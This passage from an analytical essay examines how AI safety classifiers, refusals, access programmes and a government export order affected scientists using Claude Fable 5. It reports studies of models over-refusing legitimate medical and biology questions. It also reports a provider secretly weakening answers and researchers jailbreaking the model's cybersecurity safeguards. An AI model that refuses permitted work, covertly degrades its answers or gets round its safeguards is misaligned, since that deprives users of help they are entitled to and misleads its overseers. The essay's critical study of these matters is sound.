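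Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for one of its models. The scores were comparable because OpenAI had let Microsoft use the same test data and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish a score too, but noted that securities law might prevent it. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally required quiet period until 14 December, and investors could ask why its prospectus had not included such a figure.

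## Safeguards that block scientists' requests to AI models

Companies that publish little about their models may still let scientists use them. Biologists use AI models to interpret results, plan experiments and design proteins, and some laboratories use one to run a series of specialised programs with little human help. When a safeguard blocks such a request, the scientist loses a research tool, regardless of how much the company has published.

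Developers train models to decline certain requests. Some developers also use safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's replies.

### How a safety classifier works

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic describes how it built a classifier to block harmful requests. Staff wrote a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, for what the classifier should block and allow. They produced training data from these rules, trained the classifier on it, and checked that it still blocked harmful requests. When it blocked too many harmless ones, they rewrote the rules and trained it again.

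A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic adds a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones.

The rules are hard to write because much research is dual use, meaning it can serve both medicine and an attack. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can describe their work as research of this kind, and the classifier's only input is the text.

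When a classifier flags a request, the response depends on how the person is using the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report for Fable 5, the company's apps pass the request to a less capable model and tell the user. This is called a fallback. Programmers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. A fallback can lower the quality of the answer a scientist gets, and a refusal can stop an automated experiment halfway.

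### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

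The balance improves quickly as the false-positive rate falls. In the table the classifier always catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Number of harmless requests flagged | Share of all flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,950 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Reducing false positives sometimes means missing more harmful requests. Suppose a company that receives about a million harmless requests could cut its false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but would then catch only 90 harmful requests instead of 99. It would unblock about 9,000 harmless requests and let through nine more harmful ones, a ratio of a thousand to one. If a wrongful block wastes $5 of a scientist's time, keeping the 1 per cent rate is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request prevents more than $5,000 of expected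 harm. Stopping a request that brought a terrorist even slightly closer to causing a pandemic would easily prevent that much, but most misuse is much less serious.

The example treats requests one at a time, but a research project may involve hundreds. If a biologist makes 200 harmless requests and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the chance per request is 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to about 18 per cent. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster by subject, so one laboratory may have requests blocked every day while another never does.

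### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the most capable model it had offered to the public. It had also built Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

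Anthropic bases its case for the biology classifier on its own tests and those of outside experts it engaged. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model still could not replace the rare specialists needed to invent a new biological or chemical weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The trials were small. In one, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Testers also found that the model made arithmetic errors and struggled to produce original ideas. The tests give reasonable grounds for concern, but they can't measure how often people would try to misuse the model or succeed.

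Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Biologists would not have had Fable 5 during that delay either, so the blocks left them no worse off, and everyone else got the model sooner. Launching with a more precise classifier would have been better for biologists, if Anthropic could have built one in time.

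Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that, at launch, Anthropic said at least 95 per cent of sessions ran without any fallback. That figure covers all users, including people who never mentioned biology, so a biologist could still meet a fallback in nearly every session.

Anthropic initially used the classifier for frontier AI development to weaken answers without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, which covered requests for help with tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated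 in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Those small figures could still mean a heavy burden for a few people. If the affected organisations made up 0.1 per cent of customers and sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30 per cent of their requests. The true share is probably lower, because organisations that build AI tend to send more requests than other customers.

Researchers found the passage within hours and objected loudly. On 10 June, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible but kept it in place. Flagged requests would now fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the switch shown to the user, and programmers would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson said, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic revised the system card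 on 11 June and recorded the change in its list of corrections.

A US government order then took Fable 5 offline until the start of July. On 7 August Anthropic announced that, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses were exempt. In Anthropic's own testing, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. People could now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks.

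The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and passed them to a newer fallback model, Claude Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It promised to fix this by giving vetted scientists special access, and has since introduced a verification programme for them.

The 85 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect on discovery. Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before or after the change, or the proportion of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic also counts dual-use work as something the classifier is supposed to block, so when a vaccine designer asks a legitimate question about a virus and gets a fallback, the company would not call this a false positive. The August update mainly helped patients, students and clinicians.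 For research biologists working on viruses, toxins or new molecules, the model was about as restricted as before.

### How often models refuse legitimate science

In an independent test before the August update, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues put 6,845 questions from eight standard test sets to Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). They counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, or 28 per cent. It refused 17 per cent of questions from a US medical licensing examination, 20 per cent of those about published abstracts and 42 per cent of those about images of diseased tissue, but apparently none from the two radiology sets. On the text questions, none of the other models refused more than 0.4 per cent.

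The most extreme result came from a test set on rare diseases, in which the model reads a list of symptoms and suggests ten diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When the researchers repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt, it refused 1,011 of them again. It refused nearly every case in a group of mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, but refused cases of autoimmune disease in adults less often. A list of possible diagnoses for a sick child would be of very little use to anyone building a weapon, so the safeguards appear to be too broad.

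Okonkwo and colleagues expected Anthropic's fallback to send refused questions to Opus 4.8, but found no sign that it did. This was because they used the API, where, according to the system card, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and leaves developers to set up a fallback. A doctor using the app would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, which refused none of the rare-disease cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 27 per cent of them.

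The study also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy users lose when the fallback works. On the licensing examination, Fable 5 got 96.6 per cent of the questions it answered right and Opus 4.8 got 95.0 per cent, so a user who fell back would have lost very little. On a harder set of specialist questions, the scores were 66.1 and 52.7 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5's score leaves out the questions it refused. Still, the loss seems to grow as questions get harder, which is bad for researchers because they have the hardest questions.

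Other evidence suggests that advanced work is also more likely to trigger a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that an earlier classifier wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, and 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a set written to challenge specialists. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes while resisting attacks equally well. The researchers concluded that the mistakes came mostly from the classifier's limited ability and would become less common as the technology improved. The August update partly supports this, since Anthropic greatly reduced fallbacks in two months, but it did so by rewriting the rules as well as by retraining.

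Fable 5's refusals on the licensing examination followed a similar pattern. Questions from the first stage, which covers basic science, made up 92 per cent of the questions it refused but only 45 per cent of those it answered. The classifier blocked questions about the biology behind medicine far more often than questions about decisions on patient care.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests more carefully whether models can tell risky research from safe research. The researchers wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing little except the target. In the harmless version of one task, the model is asked for a molecule that binds to EGFR, a human protein. In the riskiest version, the target is a bacterial toxin that the US government strictly controls. The researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Another 15 prompts were open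 requests for help with something harmful, with no legitimate purpose given. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

| Model | Harmless targets | High-risk targets, research purpose | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
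| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and only 3 per cent of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse obvious misuse without blocking ordinary protein design. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, but Weidener and colleagues found no improvement in its handling of high-risk targets.

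These results are awkward for Anthropic, but they don't prove that its stricter settings achieved nothing. Opus 4.6 already refused every high-risk request, so the test could not show an improvement. The openly harmful prompts were also easy to recognise. Anthropic says it builds its classifiers to withstand people who disguise what they want, which the main test did not measure. A wide safety margin might help against disguised requests. The authors also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and describe refusals as a practical problem for automated research.

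The middle column also needs careful interpretation, because its prompts described legitimate research and a refusal could have either prevented a weapon or obstructed work on an antidote. Whether a high score is good depends on who was asking, which the model cannot determine. The four Claude models tested refused 10 per cent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 per cent of harmless requests to design an enzyme. They were stricter with requests to make something than with requests to understand it. This is a sensible rule of thumb for reducing weapons risk, but it blocks much harmless work in biotechnology.

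Refusals can even obstruct biosecurity. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether three Claude models could screen biological sequences for hazards, using both toxins and harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 and 7 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but far fewer harmless sequences, which again suggests that false positives can fall a long way with little loss of caution. But refusing to examine a toxin does not identify it, so neither of these two models would have been much use to a laboratory that wanted a screening tool.

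An earlier study is weaker evidence. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, asked four models 512 questions, of which 86 per cent were about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent, Grok-2 20 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10 per cent and a Mistral model none. Some of the questions asked about the effects or industrial uses of a drug, but others asked how to make an illegal drug stronger, and refusing those is no loss to science. The study shows that companies set very different limits on what their models would answer, but not which limits were right.

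### Three complaints about Fable 5

Critics of Fable 5 objected to its restrictions, to the concealment of one of them, and to Anthropic's freedom to use the model for work that the company would not let others do. They often did not separate these complaints.

#### The restrictions

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that science advances when many independent practitioners test one another's ideas, and that it cannot advance inside a few companies that keep the best models for themselves. This is close to Polanyi's view of science as mutual adjustment. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain team, pointed out that the whole field, including Anthropic, had benefited from open research such as the transformer paper. He compared the ban on building rival models to Google forbidding people to use its search engine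 for work on competing search engines.

The most detailed complaint from a biologist is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous guest post published by Cremieux. The author argues that a company making strong claims about biological risk should have to prove them, and that outsiders can't check Anthropic's proof because it keeps the test questions private. The author therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test Anthropic had released, and reported several mistakes. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from mice. The author suggests that if Anthropic made the public test carelessly, it may have made the private ones carelessly too.

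Errors in a test of data analysis are a fair reason to want an outside inspection of the test of weapons knowledge, though they are only indirect evidence about it. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep the dangerous questions private, since a detailed exam on how to obtain a pathogen could help someone obtain one. The company could show the questions to a few qualified critics without publishing them.

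Anthropic defends the biology restrictions mainly on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that Fable 5 could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere. The defence depends on the second claim. When ChatGPT and Claude limited their help to a researcher in Nigeria who was designing a Lassa fever vaccine, the researcher completed the design with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. If attackers can also do well enough with another company's model, the safeguard inconveniences scientists without protecting anyone. If Fable 5 is much better than the alternatives, the safeguard does more good, but scientists also lose more.

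Refusal rates don't fully measure how much safeguards hinder scientists, because scientists who give up on a model make no requests for it to refuse. One reader of Lambert's post, who works on AI models of the genome, wrote that they would not even try to use Fable 5. The studies of refusals also didn't follow scientists afterwards to see whether they found another tool, waited or dropped the idea. The evidence that classifiers blocked legitimate requests is strong, but there is much less evidence that they prevented discoveries.

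The biology restrictions can be attributed to safety. Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so the company was turning biologists away from its most expensive product. The limits on AI development are harder to attribute. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, a ban the company described as standard in the industry. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic therefore had commercial, national security and safety reasons for the same restriction, and it might well have imposed it for commercial reasons alone. Mowshowitz accepts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* that competition may have been part of the motive, but considers the restriction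 legitimate either way.

Anthropic said the limits on AI development would not affect the vast majority of AI research. Another of Lambert's readers reported that a classifier had flagged a question about why a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had led to so little further work. This is a single anecdote, but asking about the history of an idea is part of what scientists mean by free exchange. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusal entirely.

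#### The concealment

Lambert said he lost more trust over the hidden weakening than he would have over an open restriction. There is a scientific reason to agree with him, because a researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may believe it, build on it, or publish a finding that the model is bad at the task, while one who gets a refusal knows it and can go elsewhere. Anyone measuring how well Fable 5 could help to train other models, which is an important question for safety, would have recorded too low a score without knowing why.

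Developers publish documents describing how they train their models to behave, but the hidden safeguard could change that behaviour while the model was in use. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that companies should give the public guarantees about this stage as well.

The passage that Willison quotes explains why Anthropic wanted the restriction but not why it wanted to hide it. Anthropic may have hidden it because users who see a block know exactly which requests to rephrase. But that reason would apply equally to weapons research, where Anthropic chose to tell users about the block. Hiding the restriction also damages trust in every other answer, because a user who gets a weak reply can no longer tell whether it is the best the model can do. The complaint about concealment was the hardest to rebut, and Anthropic gave way on it in about a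 day. However, Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its own safety report, which is how its critics learned of it.

#### Anthropic's own use of the model

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path because it already had the leading model and was keeping that model's help with frontier AI research for itself. He proposed that the leading laboratory stop using its best model to develop AI and give everyone else access to that model, so that the frontier would stay where it was.

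Howard's proposal would work only until rivals used the leader's model to catch up, which would create the close race that worried Bostrom. Howard was also concerned that the restriction would concentrate power, and the objection about timing does not rebut that concern.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the limits on AI development. It was worried about speeding up AI development overall, a concern that also applies to its own staff, who had used Mythos 5 extensively before the release. It was also worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic can consistently exempt itself on the second ground if its safeguards really are better, but it makes that judgement itself and benefits from it.

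Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was talking about the hidden version of the safeguard, but the exemption remained after Anthropic made the safeguard visible. The exemption also extends to biology. Anthropic says its own protein designers, using Mythos 5, sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and an outside biologist using Fable 5 could not have attempted the same work.

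Lambert thinks Anthropic should have set up a programme before the launch to give academics and non-profit researchers the model without these safeguards. The company would have to check who they were, which he regards as the only valid argument for controlling access.

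## Access by permission: who may use, study and report on the most capable models

Lambert's idea of checking who researchers are, then giving them a model without the safeguards, is a form of structured access, which falls between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model secret. Toby Shevlane described this approach in *Structured Access* (2022) as an alternative to releasing a model openly. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and users send it requests over the internet. Because users never have the weights, they can't remove the safeguards, and the developer decides who may use the model and for what.

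| | Open weights | Structured access | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can question the model | Anyone with enough computing power | Users the developer accepts | Staff |
| Who can examine or alter its workings | Anyone with enough computing power | Users with special permission | Staff |
| Whether outsiders can repeat an experiment years later | Yes, with a saved copy | Only if the developer keeps that version running | No |
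| Whether the developer can withdraw it after misuse | No | Yes | Yes |

How much restricted access hinders researchers depends on their work. A chemist who wants help planning a synthesis needs only good answers, but an interpretability researcher needs to see the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely expose. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that testers who can only send requests will miss faults they could find by examining or retraining the model.

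### How a trusted-access programme works

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for biologists whose legitimate work Fable 5's classifier would otherwise block. In April 2026, OpenAI released a separate model for biology and drug discovery, GPT-Rosalind, to organisations it had approved. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives selected partners Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

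The company first decides who may apply. OpenAI, for example, initially offered GPT-Rosalind to business customers in the United States. A rule like this is easy to enforce, but it means the company turns away many harmless people without looking at their work.

Applicants then have to prove their identity and show that their research is legitimate. In its launch announcement for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asked for research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and limits on which staff could use the model. A company can confirm an applicant's employer in minutes, but their purpose is much harder to confirm because so much biology is dual use.

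A company can lift only some limits for approved users. It could exempt a virologist from its biology classifier, for example, but keep the one for cybersecurity. It can then review approved users' requests afterwards and withdraw access from anyone who misuses the model. This interrupts scientists less than blocking their requests, but it reveals a laboratory's unpublished ideas to a company that may be working on the same problem.

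Vetting can greatly reduce the burden that safeguards place on science. The imaginary model discussed earlier receives a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful. Suppose its classifier blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones, all from professional biologists. Turning the classifier off for everyone would unblock the 50,000 but let through 99 more harmful requests. If vetting admits all the biologists and only one harmful request comes from someone who passes, turning the classifier off just for vetted users would unblock the same 50,000 and let through at most one more harmful request.

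But that one request could be worse than the average of the other 98, because a person who passes the vetting probably has training and a laboratory. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He would have passed almost any credential check. Vetting works best against amateurs, and a company that relies on it still needs to monitor the people it lets in.

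### Who is left out

Small laboratories are at a disadvantage even when an AI company has nothing against them. Suppose checking an organisation takes $500 of staff time. That is 50 cents per user for a drug company with 1,000 users, but $250 per user for a laboratory with two. An AI company with few reviewers will naturally start with its largest customers.

Researchers abroad may be ineligible, or may work at institutions that an American reviewer has never heard of. Rules that favour American institutions can therefore exclude the people closest to a disease. The Nigerian vaccine designer who turned to DeepSeek, for example, was working on Lassa fever, which is endemic in West Africa. Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them. Any trusted-access programme also departs from Merton's norm of universalism, because it has to consider who is asking.

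A company could reduce these losses by letting universities or professional societies vouch for applicants, and by allowing appeals. It could also publish how many people it rejects and why. Discoveries by approved users are poor evidence that a programme is working well, because the scientists who lose out are those who were turned away or never applied.

Requiring permission also gives researchers who study the companies themselves a reason to soften their criticism, because they may need the same company's approval again next year.

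### The US order of 12 June 2026

Companies also depend on permission for access to their own models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using them. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

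Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order was based on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* adds that officials were reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alarmed them.

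Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It says several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

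Stamos organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders called on the government to reverse the order. They argued that the order would slow down the people who find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Programmers often need a working demonstration of an attack to understand a flaw and test the repair, so a model that can't write one is less useful to them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had said that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, helped it find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single version. Defenders clearly stood to lose a useful tool, although the Firefox figure doesn't measure how many flaws went unrepaired during the suspension.

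On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day, after 19 days without it. The suspension changed little for research biologists, because Fable 5 had already been blocking nearly all their requests.

The order also led to a restriction that outlasted it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The restriction may therefore have hindered programmers doing harmless work.

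The order was a safety measure in the broad sense, because the government was concerned about harm from misuse. But the government overruled Anthropic's safety staff, who had approved the release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the government's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had only a minor role. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, which *Transformer* attributes to rivalry among people close to the president.

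The order also restricted people by nationality, so it treated a French vaccine designer like a hostile intelligence officer. A safety team would instead choose something like a classifier, which sorts requests by content, however clumsily. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who studies cybersecurity, thinks the government used export controls because it wanted to block everyone, including Americans. If he is right, officials got what they wanted because Anthropic had no nationality check.

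Critics of AI safety can still argue that safety researchers contributed. Anthropic had spent months emphasising how dangerous its Mythos models could be, and Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that this message may now be working against the company. An official who has heard that a model is exceptionally dangerous may act on news that somebody has bypassed its safeguards before learning that Haiku can do the same thing.

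As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a shared way to score such bypasses, known as jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the suspension, but only if officials had been willing to follow it.

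### Mathematics from unreleased models

Some models are available only inside the company that built them. In the autumn of 2026, models like these produced mathematical results that anyone could check.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web, they included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

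On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the logarithmic integral, the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x*, is never wrong by more than a constant multiple of √*x* log *x*.

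Alpöge released a four-page note and a proof in Lean, with no conventional paper. The archive holds about 175,000 files, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. People don't have to read all that code, because a computer can check that each step follows from the last. They still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rest on hidden assumptions.

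The checks took about a day. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematics library, jointly certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the library's own statement of the problem, and separate programs then validated the proof, which is about 17 million lines long.

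Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement on which many other results depend, but the certificate covers only the classical version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, notes that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

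Outsiders can't check how the proof came about. The announcement did not name the version of Claude, and later coverage describes it as an internal one. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach over several months and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He credits Claude with one specific idea, setting the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts to the square root of a quantity *X*. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics. All this is his own testimony, and nobody else can run the same model on the same problem to see how often it succeeds, what it costs, or how much depends on his guidance.

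None of that affects whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians have never had to document how they came by an idea, and a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever found it. But it does matter to anyone who wants to know what AI can now do in mathematics, or to use the same method on another problem. In Polanyi's jigsaw, everyone can see the new piece, but only one company's employees can use the tool that found it.

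Some mathematicians were uneasy about the proof for a different reason. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understands it. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticised Alpöge for releasing the proof without fully understanding it. Releasing the model would not solve this problem, because every step of the proof is already public. People still need an explanation short enough to follow, which Alpöge has promised to write.

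A dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow, shows a greater danger to free exchange. Alpöge was working on the problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University when OpenAI heard that rivals were close to a solution. OpenAI put a reported 10,000 AI agents on the problem and claimed to have solved it in September. Buckmaster said OpenAI's solution followed the approach he and Alpöge had been pursuing with help from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports accusations that OpenAI used unpublished research mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing. Even if the accusations are false, mathematicians who believe them may stop sharing unfinished work with AI models, and perhaps with colleagues at AI companies.

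Safety concerns explain little of this, because developers test and improve every model internally before release. Some discoveries would therefore come from unreleased models even if nobody worried about misuse. Alpöge's short delay in announcing the proof also seems to have been for commercial reasons. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about it on a Sunday, and suggests he waited to announce it until the company had floated its shares that Thursday. A critic could blame safety concerns for the time a model stays internal beyond what testing and competition would require, but would need evidence of how long that is.

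### A safe harbour for outside testers

Safety researchers outside AI companies also face restrictions. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it, and the company's systems may then close the researcher's account for misuse.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts. Legal protection alone would not be enough, because a researcher who loses access can't finish the study.

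More than 200 researchers signed a letter in March 2024 urging AI companies to allow independent safety checks. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they believed companies were applying rules against misuse so broadly that auditors were afraid to test models without explicit approval. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a review that found seven companies' policies on independent testing inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers could wait for access programmes that did not respond, or risk breaking the rules and losing their accounts.

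Critics of AI safety are largely right that rules against misuse made researchers reluctant to study the models, though the researchers held back were working on safety themselves. Commercial interests probably played some part too, because a company that bans a tester also avoids an embarrassing result.

Because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, the proposal would protect testers based on their conduct rather than their job titles. It would cover those who report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it, but not those who sell it. The company can't tell the two apart until they act, so it would have to tolerate some alarming requests in the meantime.

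In a sequel, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for testers to report flaws, company programmes that accept reports about many kinds of flaw and protect those who send them, and a shared centre to pass reports to every developer affected. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so without a shared centre, a tester who warns one company may leave the rest exposed.

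After the June order, Anthropic took a limited step towards openness by launching a programme for security researchers to report ways of bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. But the order may discourage such openness. Amazon's researchers tested another company's model and reported a weakness, and the model was then unavailable for almost three weeks. Other developers could reasonably conclude that outside testing puts their business at risk.

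In the apology that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic gave probing as one reason for hiding its limits on AI development. But probing is how outsiders discover that a safeguard is weak or blocks too much.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Some assessors now work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. They can learn far more than an outsider with an account, but they have to accept limits on what they reveal.

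METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has worked under such limits for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit, partly because METR did it under non-disclosure agreements. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. These rules resemble Conjecture's policy on information hazards, but METR also uses them to protect other organisations' commercial secrets.

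Confidential access has not prevented METR from publishing criticism. Anthropic gave it non-public material for a review of part of the company's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An outsider without that material could not have judged the argument as well.

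In September 2026 Amodei said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But in October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work.

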